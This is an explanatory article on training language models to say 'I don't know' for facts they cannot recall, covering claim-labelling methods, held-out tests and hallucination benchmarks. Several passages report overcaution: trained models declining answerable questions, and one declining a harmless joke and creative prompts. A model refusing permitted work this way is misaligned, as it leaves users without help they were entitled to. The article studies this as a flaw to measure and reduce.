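Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate recall from learning new facts. They searched large text collections to estimate how often each fact's subject and answer appear together. They then trained two Qwen3 models on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together, and tested them on facts whose subject and answer often did. The models had got the facts in both sets wrong in three attempts. The two sets also contained different kinds of fact.

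Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the frequent facts, none of which was in the training set, from 0 to 10.1 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and to 7.1 percent for the 30-billion one. Fine-tuning on the same training questions, with the correct answers supplied, raised it to less than 1 percent. Some improvement was likely by chance, because the facts were chosen after a model had missed them three times, but the fine-tuned models had the same advantage and barely improved. The frequent facts are the closest match to Model B's problem because the models had probably read them many times.

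The researchers also tested what made the difference in the smaller model:

| Training method | Right answers on frequent facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on supplied answers | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers, collected once | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning on its own right answers, collected afresh throughout | 9.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with fresh answers | 10.1% |

In this experiment, also penalising wrong answers made little difference. Yang and colleagues found a larger benefit from the penalty. Llama scored 46.4 percent on Natural Questions with it and 36.7 percent when it learned only from its right answers. In both studies, practice on the model's own fresh answers improved recall more than copying a supplied answer, which did little.

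This favours keeping Model B's question out of the fine-tuning data and using it, or other hard questions, in an earlier round of recall training that rewards "Oasis" only when the model produces it. The builder would then repeat the procedure on the retrained model and write the abstention examples for that model. Gao and colleagues' two-stage training is similar in that the model practises recall before it faces the full penalty for wrong answers.

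A builder who can't run this extra training has a harder choice. Model B's chance of answering correctly is close to zero, so with any reasonable penalty for wrong answers, its present users are better off if it abstains. Where wrong answers are harmful, as in a medical reference tool, that is a good reason to teach "I don't know" even though the model has stored the fact. The builder should record such questions separately, because a later version of the model may be able to answer them.

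## How are claims labelled in answers of a paragraph or more?

Builders of training data for long answers label each claim separately. One label per question works when the answer is a single name or date, but a longer answer can mix correct recall with invention. A biography of Amelia Earhart contains dozens of facts, and a model may recall that she was an American aviator but invent her date of birth. Labelling the whole request "known" would train the model to keep inventing such details, while labelling it "unknown" would train it to withhold everything it can recall. Even a single sentence can mix the two, as in an example from *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) that states Earhart's nationality, profession and date of birth.

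### Splitting an answer into claims

A language model usually splits the answer into claims, which are statements that can each be checked separately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, but another 13 made no sense out of context. Claims like those 13 are a problem if the builder wants to turn claims into questions, because no model can answer "When was she born?" without knowing who "she" is.

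*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that an answer's score also depends on how a model splits it into claims. If the Earhart sentence gave a wrong date of birth, it would be two-thirds right when split into three claims, but only half right if the model kept "American aviator" as one claim. The model might also correct the date while splitting the sentence, without anyone noticing, and the false statement would then count as true.

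Becker and colleagues used a model to split 3,467 answers into 64,301 claims, or about 18.5 per answer. Volunteers had written the answers for Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The model was told to list everything a student would have to learn to produce each answer, including things the answer leaves unstated. For a haiku, for example, the list would include the fact that a haiku has three lines.

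About 62 percent of the claims depended on knowledge of this kind. The other 38 percent came from the user's prompt, opinion or general reasoning. For example, one user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. Answering "no" takes logic but no stored fact. Becker and colleagues kept all the claims in this 38 percent without testing them.

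### Four ways to decide which claims to keep

Becker and colleagues compared four methods, two of them their own, by fine-tuning the same small base model, Qwen3 4B, on differently edited versions of the Open Assistant answers.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) doesn't label claims. It replaced the human answers to factual prompts with text from the base model, on the assumption that most of what a model writes is recalled rather than made up. It kept the human answers to other prompts, such as requests for stories. In an earlier test that suggested this approach, 55.4 percent of the claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies were correct when it could look things up, and 39.1 percent when it couldn't. But fine-tuning it on the biographies written with lookup left it at 35.7 percent correct, compared with 37.9 percent after fine-tuning on its unaided ones. FLAME's weakness is that anything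 the base model makes up goes into the training set.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept the human answers but cut the claims that the model seemed unsure of. Becker and colleagues call this method UNIT-cut. At each token *x* of a claim, it takes the model's most likely alternatives, and a second model sorts them into those that keep the claim's meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The claim's uncertainty is

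*u* = 1 − ∏ *M*(*x*) / (*M*(*x*) + *C*(*x*)),

where *M*(*x*) is the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, *C*(*x*) is the total for those that contradict it, and the product covers every token in the claim. Suppose that after "Earhart was born in", the model gives 1897 a probability of 0.3, other years 0.2 and "Kansas" 0.5. "Kansas" doesn't contradict 1897, so the formula ignores it. If the rest of the claim is certain, *u* = 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

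Wu and colleagues cut the most uncertain quarter of all claims. Because that share is fixed, a model that knew nearly everything would lose as many claims as one that knew very little. Uncertainty is also a weak signal of whether a claim is true. Even with the best threshold, it separated true claims from false ones in the trained models' answers with at most about 62 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

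Evidence Rewrite, the first of Becker and colleagues' own methods, also starts from the base model's text. The model drafts an answer and expands it, and a checking program compares each claim with Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini then writes the training answer using only the supported claims. This removes made-up claims that are false, but a lucky guess still counts as something the model knows.

Their other method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim:

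1. GPT-5 mini writes five questions about the claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw a supporting answer and at most two draw a contradicting one.
5. GPT-5 mini deletes the unknown claims from the human answer with as few changes as possible. If too little is left, it replaces the whole answer with an abstention.

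The fees for GPT-5 mini came to about $44 for the whole collection, or just over a cent per answer.

### The Recall Rewrite rule applied to one claim

Suppose a human-written answer includes the claim that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The base model's answers, invented here, might look like this:

| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk (supports) | The Haçienda (contradicts) |
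| Which venue hosted Oasis's first concert? | The Boardwalk (supports) | The Boardwalk (supports) |
| At which club did Oasis make their live debut? | A club in Manchester (neither) | The Boardwalk (supports) |
| What was the venue of Oasis's first public performance? | The Haçienda (contradicts) | A local club (neither) |
| Where did Oasis first play live? | Manchester (neither) | A small venue (neither) |

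Three questions get a supporting answer and two get a contradicting one, so the claim counts as known, although only four of the ten answers are right. If the last answer had been "The Haçienda", a third question would have got a contradicting answer and the claim would have counted as unknown.

The rule is therefore lenient towards vague answers and strict about wrong ones. If every answer either supports or contradicts the claim, and the answers are independent, a claim the model gets right 90 percent of the time passes about 95 percent of the time. At 70 percent accuracy the claim passes about half the time, and at 50 percent about one time in ten. Under these conditions, the rule amounts to an accuracy cut-off of roughly 70 percent.

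In one case, a human answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85 percent. All ten of Qwen's answers gave 27 percent, dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The method deleted the correct figure because none of Qwen's answers included it.

The labelling also went wrong for the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of the ten answers supported it, but the other three, each to a different question, named the wrong city, so the claim counted as unknown. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, had only four supporting answers but counted as known because no answer contradicted it.

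Of the 8,199 claims the method labelled unknown, 4.8 percent had at least six supporting answers. Another 19.2 percent had no contradicting answers. Some of these failed only because the judge was strict, for example by rejecting "a language model" where the claim specified a large one. Up to 24 percent of the "unknown" labels are therefore doubtful, though vague answers can also mean that the model lacks the fact.

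### Results on biographies and other descriptions

Becker and colleagues asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and for descriptions of 500 subjects from WildHalu, a test set that covers fields such as computing, finance and geography. An automated checker compared the claims with Wikipedia or web pages. Each cell in the table gives the figure for biographies first, then the figure for WildHalu.

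| Training answers | Abstentions | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 / 2 | 5,061 / 8,059 | 36.0% / 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 / 6 | 5,066 / 7,882 | 34.0% / 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 / 0 | 5,043 / 8,111 | 45.1% / 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 / 1 | 3,663 / 7,842 | 42.3% / 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 / 55 | 2,561 / 6,157 | 56.2% / 84.2% |

FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues had found that its fine-tuning stage raised accuracy on biographies from 44.7 to 49.5 percent, but they used Llama 2 70B, a much larger model whose own text may have contained fewer made-up claims.

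Recall Rewrite produced the most accurate answers but also the fewest true claims. In the biographies, it reduced false claims from about 9,000 to 2,000 and roughly halved the true ones. UNIT-cut reduced false claims to about 6,100 and lost almost no true ones. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, applied to each claim, Recall Rewrite beats UNIT-cut when the penalty *c* is above about 0.6 on biographies and about 2.7 on WildHalu.

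About 12 of the 20 percentage points that Recall Rewrite gains on biographies come from declining to write about obscure people. The other 8 come from writing shorter and more accurate biographies of the rest. For the 248 people whom both models wrote about, 48.5 percent of the ordinary model's claims were true, compared with 56.3 percent of the Recall Rewrite model's.

Most of the abstentions on biographies look justified if the only alternative is the ordinary model's full answer. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40 percent of that model's claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. But it also made roughly six true claims, along with about 21 false ones, about each person the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe. Some of the true claims were empty, such as that a singer had released several albums, but a model trained to abstain claim by claim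 could have kept the others. On WildHalu, 8 of the 55 abstentions were on subjects that the ordinary model described mostly correctly. One was Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, about which all 21 of the model's claims were true.

The number of abstentions in the training data also has a large effect on the results. Recall Rewrite had turned 302 of the human answers into abstentions. When Becker and colleagues kept the same rule for claims but included only 100 abstentions, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9 percent of its claims were supported, slightly less than with UNIT-cut.

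### When an abstention earns full marks

Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, which here is the average share of supported claims per answer. Every abstention counts as fully supported, so a model that never answered would score 100. On biographies, Recall Rewrite scores 76.4 and ordinary fine-tuning 34.1, but 50.4 of Recall Rewrite's points come from its 252 abstentions.

If abstentions counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would score about 26, ordinary fine-tuning 33 and UNIT-cut 42, putting Recall Rewrite last of the three instead of first. Becker and colleagues warn against taking the higher FActScore to mean better writing at equal coverage. Counting abstentions, true claims and false claims separately avoids this problem.

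### Changing only the share of known claims

The four methods produce training sets that differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of unknown claims. Becker and colleagues therefore built three more sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions. Of the claims that depend on knowledge, they kept only known ones in the first set, equal numbers of known and unknown ones in the second, and only unknown ones in the third. Each cell again shows the result for biographies, then the result for WildHalu.

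| Known claims in training | Abstentions | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 / 97 | 2,679 / 5,418 | 51.8% / 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 / 45 | 4,268 / 5,806 | 39.5% / 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 / 22 | 3,680 / 4,458 | 39.1% / 79.0% |

All three models were trained on the same number of abstentions, but only the one trained on known claims learned to abstain often on biographies. The other two training sets also included hundreds of answers full of facts the models couldn't recall, which probably offset the effect of the abstentions. This extends Gekhman and colleagues' finding about unknown facts from short answers to long ones. It also suggests that correct abstention examples help little if the rest of the training set teaches the model to guess.

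Replacing half of the known claims did about as much damage as replacing them all, so a builder may need to remove most of the unknown claims to see a benefit. The evidence comes from one small model, and the answers differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last.

Becker and colleagues also tried Recall Rewrite on OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 37.3 to 47.3 percent on biographies and from 77.9 to 82.7 percent on WildHalu. The developers' final version, which also had preference training and reinforcement learning, reached 51.8 percent on biographies and 78.5 percent on WildHalu. On biographies, the final version also made more true claims than the Recall Rewrite model, 4,860 against 3,730.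 Nobody has yet tested whether combining Recall Rewrite with the developers' later training works better than either alone.

### Abstaining on jokes and code

Some of the 302 training abstentions came from mistakes by the rewriter, not from wrong claim labels. In seven cases, including the pizza question, it replaced the answer with an abstention although every claim had passed. In 114 cases, at most a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge had failed. More than half of those 114 answers were about code. The rewriter also replaced a joke and a drawing of a cat with abstentions.

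Trained on these examples, the model abstained on 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions. Most of the 30 asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing. When asked for a short joke about a tax official, it replied that it didn't have enough information. On prompts where it didn't abstain, it did as well as the ordinary model. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding the rewriter to abstain when no claim has failed.

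They also used UnknownBench, which pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones. The table shows how often the models abstained on each kind, calculated from the published scores. The figure before each arrow is for ordinary fine-tuning, and the figure after it is for Recall Rewrite.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
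| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Invented noun in a real question | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite identified more of the unanswerable questions but roughly doubled abstentions on the answerable ones. Overall accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on the false-premise set and rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points on the other two sets. Some of the extra abstentions may be justified, because this model may not know the answer to a question labelled "answerable".

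A builder can also make an unknown claim vaguer or list it as uncertain, rather than delete it or abandon the answer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* proposes making doubtful claims vaguer, so Earhart's date of birth might become "the late nineteenth century". Recall Rewrite sometimes has this effect unintentionally. In one answer, a groundhog's "one pound of vegetation per day" became "a modest amount". Wu and colleagues' main method keeps the full answer and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure of. In their tests, though, the trained models were barely better than chance at listing the false claims and leaving out the true ones.

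### Labelling the steps of a model's reasoning

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, label the steps of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, instead of the claims in the answer. A program splits each step into claims and checks them through web search. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the new answer, so that it learns to mark its own doubtful steps and leave them out of its answer.

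The rewriting raised average factuality from 67.8 to 79.8 percent in a sample of 1,000 answers, and 96 percent of the new answers added nothing that the original reasoning and answer didn't support. Across five tests, training raised Qwen3 8B's factuality from 60.2 to 70.8 percent but lowered its helpfulness score from 79.4 to 73.1. The helpfulness score counts true claims only up to a typical number for the test, so a model can drop true claims beyond that number without lowering its score.

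Luo and colleagues' combined score gives zero to an answer with no supported claims, so a model gets zero when it abstains, whereas FActScore would give it full marks. Qwen3 8B scored 65.6 before training, 69.1 with their method and only 30.2 after training to abstain on whole answers. They conclude that abstention works poorly for long answers, but much of the gap between 30.2 and the other two scores follows from how abstentions are scored.

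The labels also mean something different from Recall Rewrite's. A lucky guess makes a step look reliable, whereas Recall Rewrite would probably reject a guess that changes from one answer to the next. Labelling whole steps can also let false claims into the training answer. Luo and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.4 works well across tests, but at that setting a step with two true claims and three false ones counts as reliable, so all five can be included.

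## How do held-out questions test whether the labels taught the right thing?

A model trained on abstention labels usually says "I don't know" more often and gives fewer wrong answers. It may have learned to abstain when it can't recall the answer, or it may have learned which subjects and phrasings came with "I don't know" in the training set. If most birthplace questions in the set had that reply, a model that abstains on every birthplace question will look well trained, even though it could have answered many of them.

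Builders can't separate these explanations using the training questions, because the model may have memorised the replies. They therefore use held-out probes, which are sets of questions about facts kept out of the abstention training data. How much a held-out probe reveals depends on what its questions still have in common with the training set.

### Taking away the shortcuts

If a training example pairs a question about where Amelia Earhart was born with "I don't know", the model could abstain on a test question about when she was born just because it associates her name with that reply. Asaria and colleagues ruled this out by splitting their questions so that no person or thing appeared in both the 700 development questions and the 700 test questions.

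Their two sets still contained the same kinds of question, and the kind of question is a clue to whether the model will answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues' model, for example, was wrong about people's birthplaces far more often than about which country a place is in. A builder can compare the trained model with a program that abstains on every type of question the model usually got wrong before abstention training. If the trained model does no better than the program, it may have learned only which types of question to abstain on. A stricter test is to leave a whole type of question out of the training set and use it only for evaluation.

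A model can also learn to abstain based on how famous a subject is, rather than on whether it knows the answer. Asaria and colleagues divided subjects into four bands by popularity and found that errors were concentrated among the obscure ones. Llama 3.1 8B got 89 percent wrong in its worst band and 32 percent wrong in its best, apparently before any abstention training. If it then learned to abstain on all the obscure subjects and answer all the famous ones, its wrong answers on 100 questions from each of those two bands would fall from 121 to 32. But it would withhold the 11 obscure facts it knew and still make all its mistakes about famous subjects. The builder can catch this by checking whether, within each band, the model abstains more often on questions it would get wrong than on questions it would get right.

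Some of the improvement might also come from extra practice on hard questions. To check, Asaria and colleagues trained models to give more weight to their answers on low-confidence questions, instead of replacing those answers with "I'm not sure". On 250 test questions, the rate of wrong answers stayed about the same. Another useful control would assign the same number of abstentions to training questions at random. A model trained this way might abstain as often as one trained on the real labels. The model trained on the real labels should get a smaller share of its answers wrong only if those labels taught it something about when to abstain.

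Questions from a different collection change the wording, format and subject at once. Gao and colleagues tested R-Tuning this way and found that it made models abstain far too often on multiple-choice science questions.

The builder should set the held-out questions aside before labelling starts and record the untrained model's answers to them. Filtering out doubtful questions later would leave only the easy cases, as in the CASAL study. Using the test questions to choose a threshold would also make the result look better than it is. The set needs to be fairly large. One of Asaria and colleagues' estimates looked striking with 250 questions but turned out to be noise with 700.

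### Questions about things that don't exist

Becker and colleagues tested Recall Rewrite on UnknownBench, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. Liu, Wang and colleagues built it from questions that no model should be able to answer, so they didn't have to find out what any particular model knew. Each of its three sets comes with answerable questions for comparison.

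| Set | Questions that call for abstention | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | 2,078 questions about made-up animals, sports, foods, countries, medicines and other nouns | 2,072 questions about real ones |
| False premises | 2,365 questions that assume a false relation between real things | 2,365 questions from the same templates |
| Altered real questions | Google searches in which an invented word replaces a random noun | The 3,000 original searches |

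The researchers took the invented words from an online name generator and put them into 10 to 15 question templates for each kind of concept. They checked by hand that the synthetic questions were unanswerable.

Answerable questions show whether a model abstains when it shouldn't. Among the 2023 models that Liu and colleagues tried, Mistral 7B abstained on slightly more of the unanswerable questions than GPT-3.5 did (53.8 versus 51.7 percent), but it also abstained on twice as many of the answerable ones (17.5 versus 8.7 percent). GPT-4, the best model, abstained on 65.1 percent of the unanswerable questions and 12.1 percent of the answerable ones. Some abstentions on answerable questions may have been justified, since GPT-4 got only 53.7 percent of the original searches right.

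Without such a comparison, a model that always abstains can get a perfect score. An and colleagues report only the abstention rate on their three sets of unanswerable questions. After R-Tuning, Llama 3 8B abstained on 92 to 98 percent of them, which could mean that it recognises unanswerable questions or that it abstains on almost anything unlike its training data.

Even with good controls, invented concepts mainly test whether a model can detect unfamiliar words. False premises are harder to detect this way because every name in them is real. Neither set tests builders' most common problem, which is a real question about a familiar subject whose answer the particular model can't recall.

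### Comparing the model before and after training

To test that, An and colleagues compare the trained model with its earlier self. They call a question known if the untrained model answered it correctly, and unknown if it didn't. Each question then falls into one of five cells:

| Before training | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Abstains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (known) | *N*₁ | *N*₂ | *N*₃ |
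| Wrong (unknown) | Not counted | *N*₄ | *N*₅ |

Over-abstention appears in *N*₃, and the hallucinations that training failed to remove appear in *N*₄. The answer score, *A*, combines the share of known questions that the model still gets right with the share of its counted answers that are right:

recall = *N*₁ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃)

precision = *N*₁ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₄)

*A* = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

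This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The abstention score, *B*, is the harmonic mean of the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains, *N*₅ / (*N*₄ + *N*₅), and the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, *N*₅ / (*N*₃ + *N*₅). The combined score is the harmonic mean of *A* and *B*, and is the reliability score reported earlier for GeoDe.

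Suppose an untrained model gets 60 of 100 invented questions right. A builder trains two versions of it, one on more abstentions than the other.

| | Cautious version | Bold version |
|---|---|---|
| Known, still right (*N*₁) | 37 | 54 |
| Known, now wrong (*N*₂) | 1 | 4 |
| Known, now abstains (*N*₃) | 22 | 2 |
| Unknown, still wrong (*N*₄) | 3 | 18 |
| Unknown, now abstains (*N*₅) | 37 | 22 |
| Answer score (*A*) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
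| Abstention score (*B*) | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Combined score | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The cautious version has a recall of 37/60, or 62 percent, and a precision of 37/41, or 90 percent, so *A* is 0.73. It abstains on 37 of the 40 unknown questions, and 37 of its 59 abstentions fall on unknown questions, so *B* is 0.75.

The two versions have the same combined score, but the bold one gives 22 wrong answers and the cautious one gives 4. If each wrong answer loses one point, the bold version scores 32 and the cautious one 33. If each loses three, the bold version scores −12 and the cautious one 25. A builder therefore needs the five counts, not just the combined score, to choose between them.

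The abstention score is even less useful on its own. On the very hard SimpleQA questions, An and colleagues' R-Tuned Llama had an abstention score of 96.1 out of 100 and an answer score of 14.6. Nearly all the questions were unknown, so a model could get a high abstention score by saying "I don't know" to everything.

One GeoDe result shows how the combined score can favour caution. Models answered questions using a document that contained the answer, which tests whether training for recall carries over to reading. Before abstention training, 71.2 percent of the answers were right and 28.8 percent were wrong. After GeoDe, using the hidden state at the end of the answer, 55.8 percent were right, a drop of more than a fifth from before training, 9.2 percent were wrong, and the models abstained on the other 35 percent. Probe-Tuning, using the hidden state at the end of the question, gave 67.3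 percent right and 13.0 percent wrong. GeoDe has the higher combined score, 69.3 against 61.0, but it is more useful to users only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### When "known" is no longer true

The labels in the table have to be based on the model's answers before training. If the builder counted a question as known only when the trained model still answers it correctly, a model that always abstains would have no known questions, so none of its abstentions would count as over-abstention.

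But training also changes what the model can recall, so the earlier labels become outdated. Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unknown facts can make a model fail on questions it used to answer reliably. If a model forgets a fact and then abstains on it, the abstention appears in the table as over-abstention even though it is now correct. Training can also let a model answer a question it used to get wrong, but An and colleagues' scores leave out those questions.

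A builder can check whether the trained model is withholding facts or has lost them by making it answer the questions on which it abstained. For the cautious version above, suppose 17 of the 22 forced answers to known questions are right. Those 17 are facts the model withholds, which points to bad labels or too many abstentions in training. The other 5 are probably facts it has lost, and better labels alone wouldn't restore them. Forced answers also supply the data for the Refusal Index.

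Chance errors make these counts less reliable, especially if the label depends on a single answer. Sampling the untrained model a second time and tabulating its answers the same way would help. The questions that move from right to wrong without training give a rough idea of how much movement to expect from chance.

### Measuring every level of caution

The cautious and bold versions might differ only in how readily they abstain. To see whether one is better at choosing when to abstain, a builder can draw a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

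The builder ranks the answers from most to least confident, then lowers the confidence threshold one answer at a time. Suppose five ranked answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk is 0 at 20 and 40 percent coverage, 1/3 at 60 percent, 1/4 at 80 percent and 2/5 at full coverage. The area under the curve is roughly the average of these five values, or 0.20. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the risk would be about 2/5 at every coverage level, and the area would be 0.40. A lower area means that the confidence ranking better separates right answers from wrong ones.

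Asaria and colleagues computed this area for average log-probability, the signal they used to choose training abstentions. Compared with a model that doesn't rank its answers, the signal reduced the area by 7, 25 and 28 percent for the three Llama models, from smallest to largest, and by 17 to 26 percent for the Qwen models. This is evidence that the signal is useful, but they measured it before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what the finished models learned.

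A model that either answers or abstains gives only one point on the curve. To get more points, a builder has to train several versions at different thresholds or, like Cheng and colleagues, train one model to respond to a stated confidence level. An and colleagues similarly varied the proportion of abstentions in a training set fixed at 20,000 examples. Models trained on fewer abstentions gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Two labelling methods that produce different numbers of abstentions can therefore get different results even if neither is better at identifying which answers the model can recall. Comparing the methods at equal coverage removes much of this problem.

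### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention. Some questions have no known answer or leave out a necessary detail, while others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or need information newer than the model's training data. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model trained to abstain on a builder's trivia questions also abstains in situations those questions never covered.

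In a 2025 test of 20 leading models, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made them worse at it, reducing abstention by 24 percent on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, which this training concentrates on. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but didn't solve the problem.

The training reward is one plausible cause. Reasoning models practise on problems with a right answer, and a program usually rewards them for finding it. Gao and colleagues' models stopped abstaining altogether when the reward treated abstentions and wrong answers alike. Pan and colleagues later adjusted the three-way reward, but this improved the benchmark results only slightly.

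The tested models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current models. They do show that a builder should repeat the held-out tests after every later stage of training, because a stage that rewards the model for always answering can undo what even good abstention labels taught it.

### Why common tests reward guessing

Builders also use test scores to choose between finished models. Most tests count only right answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to build models that guess, and that a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They want the main tests to penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty.

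OpenAI's 2025 post about their work compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

An accuracy table would put o4-mini first, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

A test that penalises errors gives a developer a reason to keep the abstentions that careful labelling produces.

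### Where leading models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test designed to correct this incentive. Models must answer questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as 0. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score was 13.

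By late 2026, the best score was 67. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones by then. The new questions lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 67 probably understates the improvement. The company also compared 86 models' scores on the public questions with their scores on private ones. The averages differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models did better by having seen the public questions.

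Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, is the top model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It gets 79 percent right. Its net score is 67, so it must get about 12 percent wrong, and the remaining 9 percent or so are abstentions and partly right answers.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but makes far fewer mistakes. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that it has the lowest hallucination rate among models that get at least 45 percent right. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as

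wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

At 45 percent accuracy, a rate of 4.2 percent means about 2.3 percent of all questions get a wrong answer and about 53 percent get an abstention or a partly right answer. Both figures are lower if the model's accuracy is higher. Fable scores higher when a wrong answer loses one point. Even if Carbon gets only 45 percent right, it scores higher than Fable once the penalty exceeds about 3.5 points.

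The definition makes hallucination rates easy to misread. Fable's 12 wrong answers per 100 questions are about 13 percent of the questions it answers, which is how Asaria and colleagues would measure the rate. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the rate is 57 percent, because Fable gives wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly. If Fable correctly answered five of the questions it now abstains on, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but its rate would rise to 12 out of 16, or 75 percent. A very small model can also score well by abstaining on most questions. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate.

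Reporting accuracy separately helps. Artificial Analysis now does this in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10 percent and avoiding hallucination for 5 percent. A model can rank very differently on the two. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the earlier Claude Fable 5 came first on accuracy and on the net score but only 15th on avoiding hallucination.

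A net score can stay nearly the same between versions even when the model's behavior changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, or 57 on the scale used above. That was below Mythos 5's score by less than the margin of error. But Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Because the net score hardly moved, the two increases must have been about equal.

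If the extra answers came from questions on which Mythos 5 abstained, the new model was right on about half of them. This change wouldn't hurt someone using the model for a pub quiz, where wrong answers carry no penalty. But if a medical reference tool were scored at one point for each right answer and minus three for each wrong one, every ten extra right answers would come with about ten wrong ones, a net loss of about 20 points.

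These results show how the finished models behave, but not whether their developers labelled the training questions well. Mythos 5 may have abstained on facts it could recall, in which case some of the new right answers corrected over-abstention. To find out, Anthropic would have to make Mythos 5 answer the questions it abstained on and count how many it got right.
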